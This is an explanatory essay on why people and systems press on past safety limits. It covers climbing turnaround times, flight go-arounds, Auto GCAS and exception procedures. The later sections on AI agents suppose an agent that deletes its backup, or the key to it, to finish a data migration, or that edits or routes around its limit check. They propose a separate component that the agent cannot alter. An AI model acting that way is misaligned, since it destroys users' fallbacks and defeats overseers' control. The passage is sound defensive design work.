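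Some students may have had a better reason to continue, since the minimum also told them roughly what market share the company could accept. But in a second version, the instructions said that the project should end if its share fell below 10 percent. The share fell to 9.5 percent, and 60 percent of students with the rule still continued, compared with 42.9 percent without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. Both versions used near misses, so they don't show what happens when a project falls far below its limit.

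Liang's results also qualify the case for bringing in a new decision-maker. When there was no minimum, students who had taken over the product were much more willing to stop than those who had launched it, but most of that difference disappeared when the product narrowly missed a minimum.

### People with the power to stop a plan

An outside enforcer needs to know that the plan has reached its limit and must have the authority to stop it. An airline dispatcher, an expedition's base-camp leader and a committee monitoring a medical trial would each need something different:

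| Enforcer | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Airline dispatcher | Current weather at the destination, fuel on board, the aircraft's limits | To withdraw approval for the destination and reach the crew by radio or data link |
| Base-camp leader | Each climber's position and oxygen, the time, the forecast | To order everyone down, including the leader on the mountain |
| Trial-monitoring committee | Results so far for each treatment group | To have a recommendation to stop reach those who can end the trial |

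In the United States, an airline dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for a flight. The dispatcher of Flight 1420 had information about the storms but suggested hurrying to beat them, so access to information doesn't guarantee caution. Whoever enforces a turnaround rule also needs to be free of pressure to keep the flight on schedule.

On Everest in 1996, nobody had both the information and the authority to enforce the turnaround time. Viesturs could see the late climbers but had no direct way to radio them, and Wilton was in radio contact with Hall but worked for him. A base-camp leader could enforce a turnaround time only if the expedition leader, too, agreed beforehand to obey an order to turn back.

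Medical trials come closer to the ideal. An independent committee can review the results during the trial, often while the investigators don't know which patients received the treatment. The committee usually uses statistical limits chosen before the trial began, and its members should have no financial stake in the result. In many trials, though, it can only recommend stopping, and the sponsor makes the final decision. A trial can also usually wait for a committee to meet, whereas a crew on final approach has only seconds.

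### Machines that carry out the fallback

When the price reaches the limit set in a stop-loss order, the broker closes the trade without asking the customer again. But customers in the study by Heimer and colleagues could move the limit before the price reached it. Automatic execution can't hold people to a plan if they can change the trigger under pressure.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to American fighter aircraft, acts without waiting for the pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, it uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, and starts a recovery at the last instant that will avoid a collision.

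A simplified calculation shows why an automatic system can wait longer than an alarm that relies on the pilot. For an aircraft in a steady dive,

height needed = descent rate × reaction time + (speed² ÷ upward acceleration) × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, descending 100 metres every second. If it can pull up at four times the acceleration of gravity, it loses about 137 metres during the pull-up. A pilot who needs two seconds to react must therefore hear the alarm at least 337 metres above the ground, while a system that reacts in 0.2 seconds can wait until 157 metres. Because the system can act later, it interferes with fewer dives that the pilot intends to pull out of safely. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighter units, accordingly says that Auto GCAS should activate only when needed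 to prevent a collision with the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes how the system recovered an F-16 after its trainee pilot lost consciousness under high acceleration.

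*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but this figure describes the system's capability, not a measured fall in deaths. The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and the trade publication Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will add it to two more types of aircraft.

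Auto GCAS is strong evidence for automatic execution but weaker evidence about plan continuation, because an unconscious pilot has not chosen to press on. Lockheed Martin also lists target fixation among the dangers the system addresses, which is closer to a crew that can think only about the runway. But an automatic go-around system would face a harder problem than avoiding terrain that hardly any pilot wants to hit. Since every landing brings the aircraft to the ground, the system would have to distinguish a bad landing from a good one.

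Some civilian aircraft can now carry out a fallback, an emergency landing, without a pilot. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that the Autoland system has had one recorded activation outside testing, which succeeded. One success is little evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on a single use.

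### A fallback check that an AI agent cannot change

The software counterpart of Auto GCAS is a separate component that holds the limit and can carry out the fallback. Consider again the agent that runs out of disk space while moving a company's records. The component could work like this:

1. Before the move begins, it restores a test copy from the backup to confirm that the backup works.
2. The agent proposes each change to the records or the backup, but only the component has permission to make it.
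3. The component works out whether a usable backup would still exist after the change, and makes the change if so.
4. If no backup would remain, or if the component cannot tell, it refuses the change, returns the records to their last safe state and alerts a person.

The component has to inspect the backup itself instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The agent must also be unable to edit the limit, switch off the component or reach the backup by another route. Unlike a penalised rule, this check doesn't weaken as the value of finishing rises, because that value isn't an input to the check.

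A component meant to preserve an agent's fallback can protect only what its definition of a fallback covers. An agent might leave a backup file untouched but delete the key needed to read it, and a component that checked only for the file would miss this. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code is a related safeguard, but the company tested whether it stopped dangerous commands, not whether it preserved a fallback.

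Developers can also try to make the agent itself more willing to stop. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to assess. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give some reason to think training can help. Their trained model handed decisions to a person when it should, whether an error was treated as twice as bad as asking or 50 times as bad, provided it was given the accuracy of its prediction.

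A model trained this way still chooses at the critical moment whether to follow the rule, like a trader who has promised not to move a stop-loss. The separate component prevents the model from overriding the rule, as a broker would by refusing to let the trader move the stop-loss.

### What a rigid rule costs

A rule that nobody can override will sometimes stop people who would have been safe. Suppose it turns back 100 climbing parties, of which two would have had a serious accident and 98 would have reached the summit and returned safely. The rule is worth having if a serious accident is more than 49 times as bad as a missed summit, and most climbers would probably agree that it is. But if turning back itself causes one serious accident, the rule prevents only one overall, and it is worth having only if an accident is more than 98 times as bad.

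Fixed limits can also be set on the wrong factors. In the simulator experiment by Zaal and colleagues, wind and visibility affected how well pilots landed more than the errors in speed and path that airlines' limits usually cover. The same limit may therefore be too strict in one wind and too lenient in another. The researchers again found that 300 feet might be an acceptable height for the decision, but suggested that some conditions may call for different limits.

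Leaving the choice to pilots would not necessarily solve this. With a 10-knot tailwind, pilots landed further along the runway and had less runway left after braking than with a 20-knot crosswind. But they indicated they would have gone around in about 15 percent of tailwind runs, compared with about 22 percent of crosswind runs. Crosswinds brought harder landings and larger sideways errors, so the pilots had some reason to worry more about them. An airline could address both dangers by setting separate limits for tailwinds and crosswinds before the flight.

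Alarms and automatic manoeuvres can introduce new dangers. Aerossurance's *HTAWS Technology* (2015) raises the possibility that an obstacle warning in poor weather led the pilot of an American air ambulance helicopter to lose control in a fatal accident in 2013. A fighter that automatically pulls up to avoid the ground could fly towards another aircraft. The US Air Force has developed an automatic system to prevent mid-air collisions, and Air Combat Command describes work to combine it with Auto GCAS.

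Sometimes turning back has become more dangerous than continuing, for example when rockfall has blocked the route down or a storm has closed in behind an aircraft. A rule that automatically sends people back would then put them in the kind of danger it was meant to prevent.

### An exception procedure

A good exception procedure lets a group continue past its turnaround limit without reopening the whole decision near the goal. Before setting out, the group lists the reasons for which it may continue. Someone with no stake in finishing approves an exception only if one of those reasons applies and the new fallback is at least as good as the one the group would give up.

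The climbing party from the earlier example must be in camp by 18:30 with an hour to spare. At 14:00, its turnaround time, it has reached the upper ridge, 45 minutes below the summit. The rule requires it to turn back. But another expedition has a stocked camp only two hours below the summit, and the party agreed beforehand that a confirmed closer shelter would justify an exception.

| Choice at 14:00 | Time at the summit | Arrival at shelter |
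|---|---|---|
| Turn back to the original camp | Not reached | 16:45 |
| Go to the summit, then the original camp | 14:45 | 18:15 |
| Go to the summit, then the closer camp | 14:45 | 16:45 |

The closer camp lets the party reach shelter as early as it would by turning back immediately, instead of using up most of its one-hour margin. The person deciding must still confirm that the camp has room and supplies, and that the climbers have enough oxygen and know the way. If the radio fails or any of this is uncertain, the original rule applies. If the exception goes ahead, 14:45 becomes the new turnaround time, and the party can't ask to extend it again just because the climb took longer than expected.

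Being near the summit, having paid for the trip or feeling strong would not count as grounds for relaxing the rule, because none of them makes the way back easier or safer. The climbing leader could report when the party expects to reach the closer camp without mentioning how near the summit is. This might keep that nearness from swaying the person who decides whether to turn back, though this is a guess based on Liang's findings.

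The experiments by Boulding and colleagues support two parts of this procedure, setting rules in advance and bringing in a new decision-maker, but they did not test the whole procedure. Whoever runs it should also review every exception afterwards, including those that ended well. If exceptions become common, either the limit is in the wrong place or the grounds for an exception are too easy to meet.

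A cockpit emergency may leave no time to consult anyone, so the captain needs the authority to depart from the rule immediately and explain the decision later.

An AI agent can usually wait. The agent that has run out of disk space might be allowed to delete its backup once a second copy exists elsewhere. The separate component would first restore a test copy from the new location, and someone who isn't waiting for the migration to finish would approve the deletion. If nobody answers, the agent stops, keeps the original backup and reports that it has run out of space.
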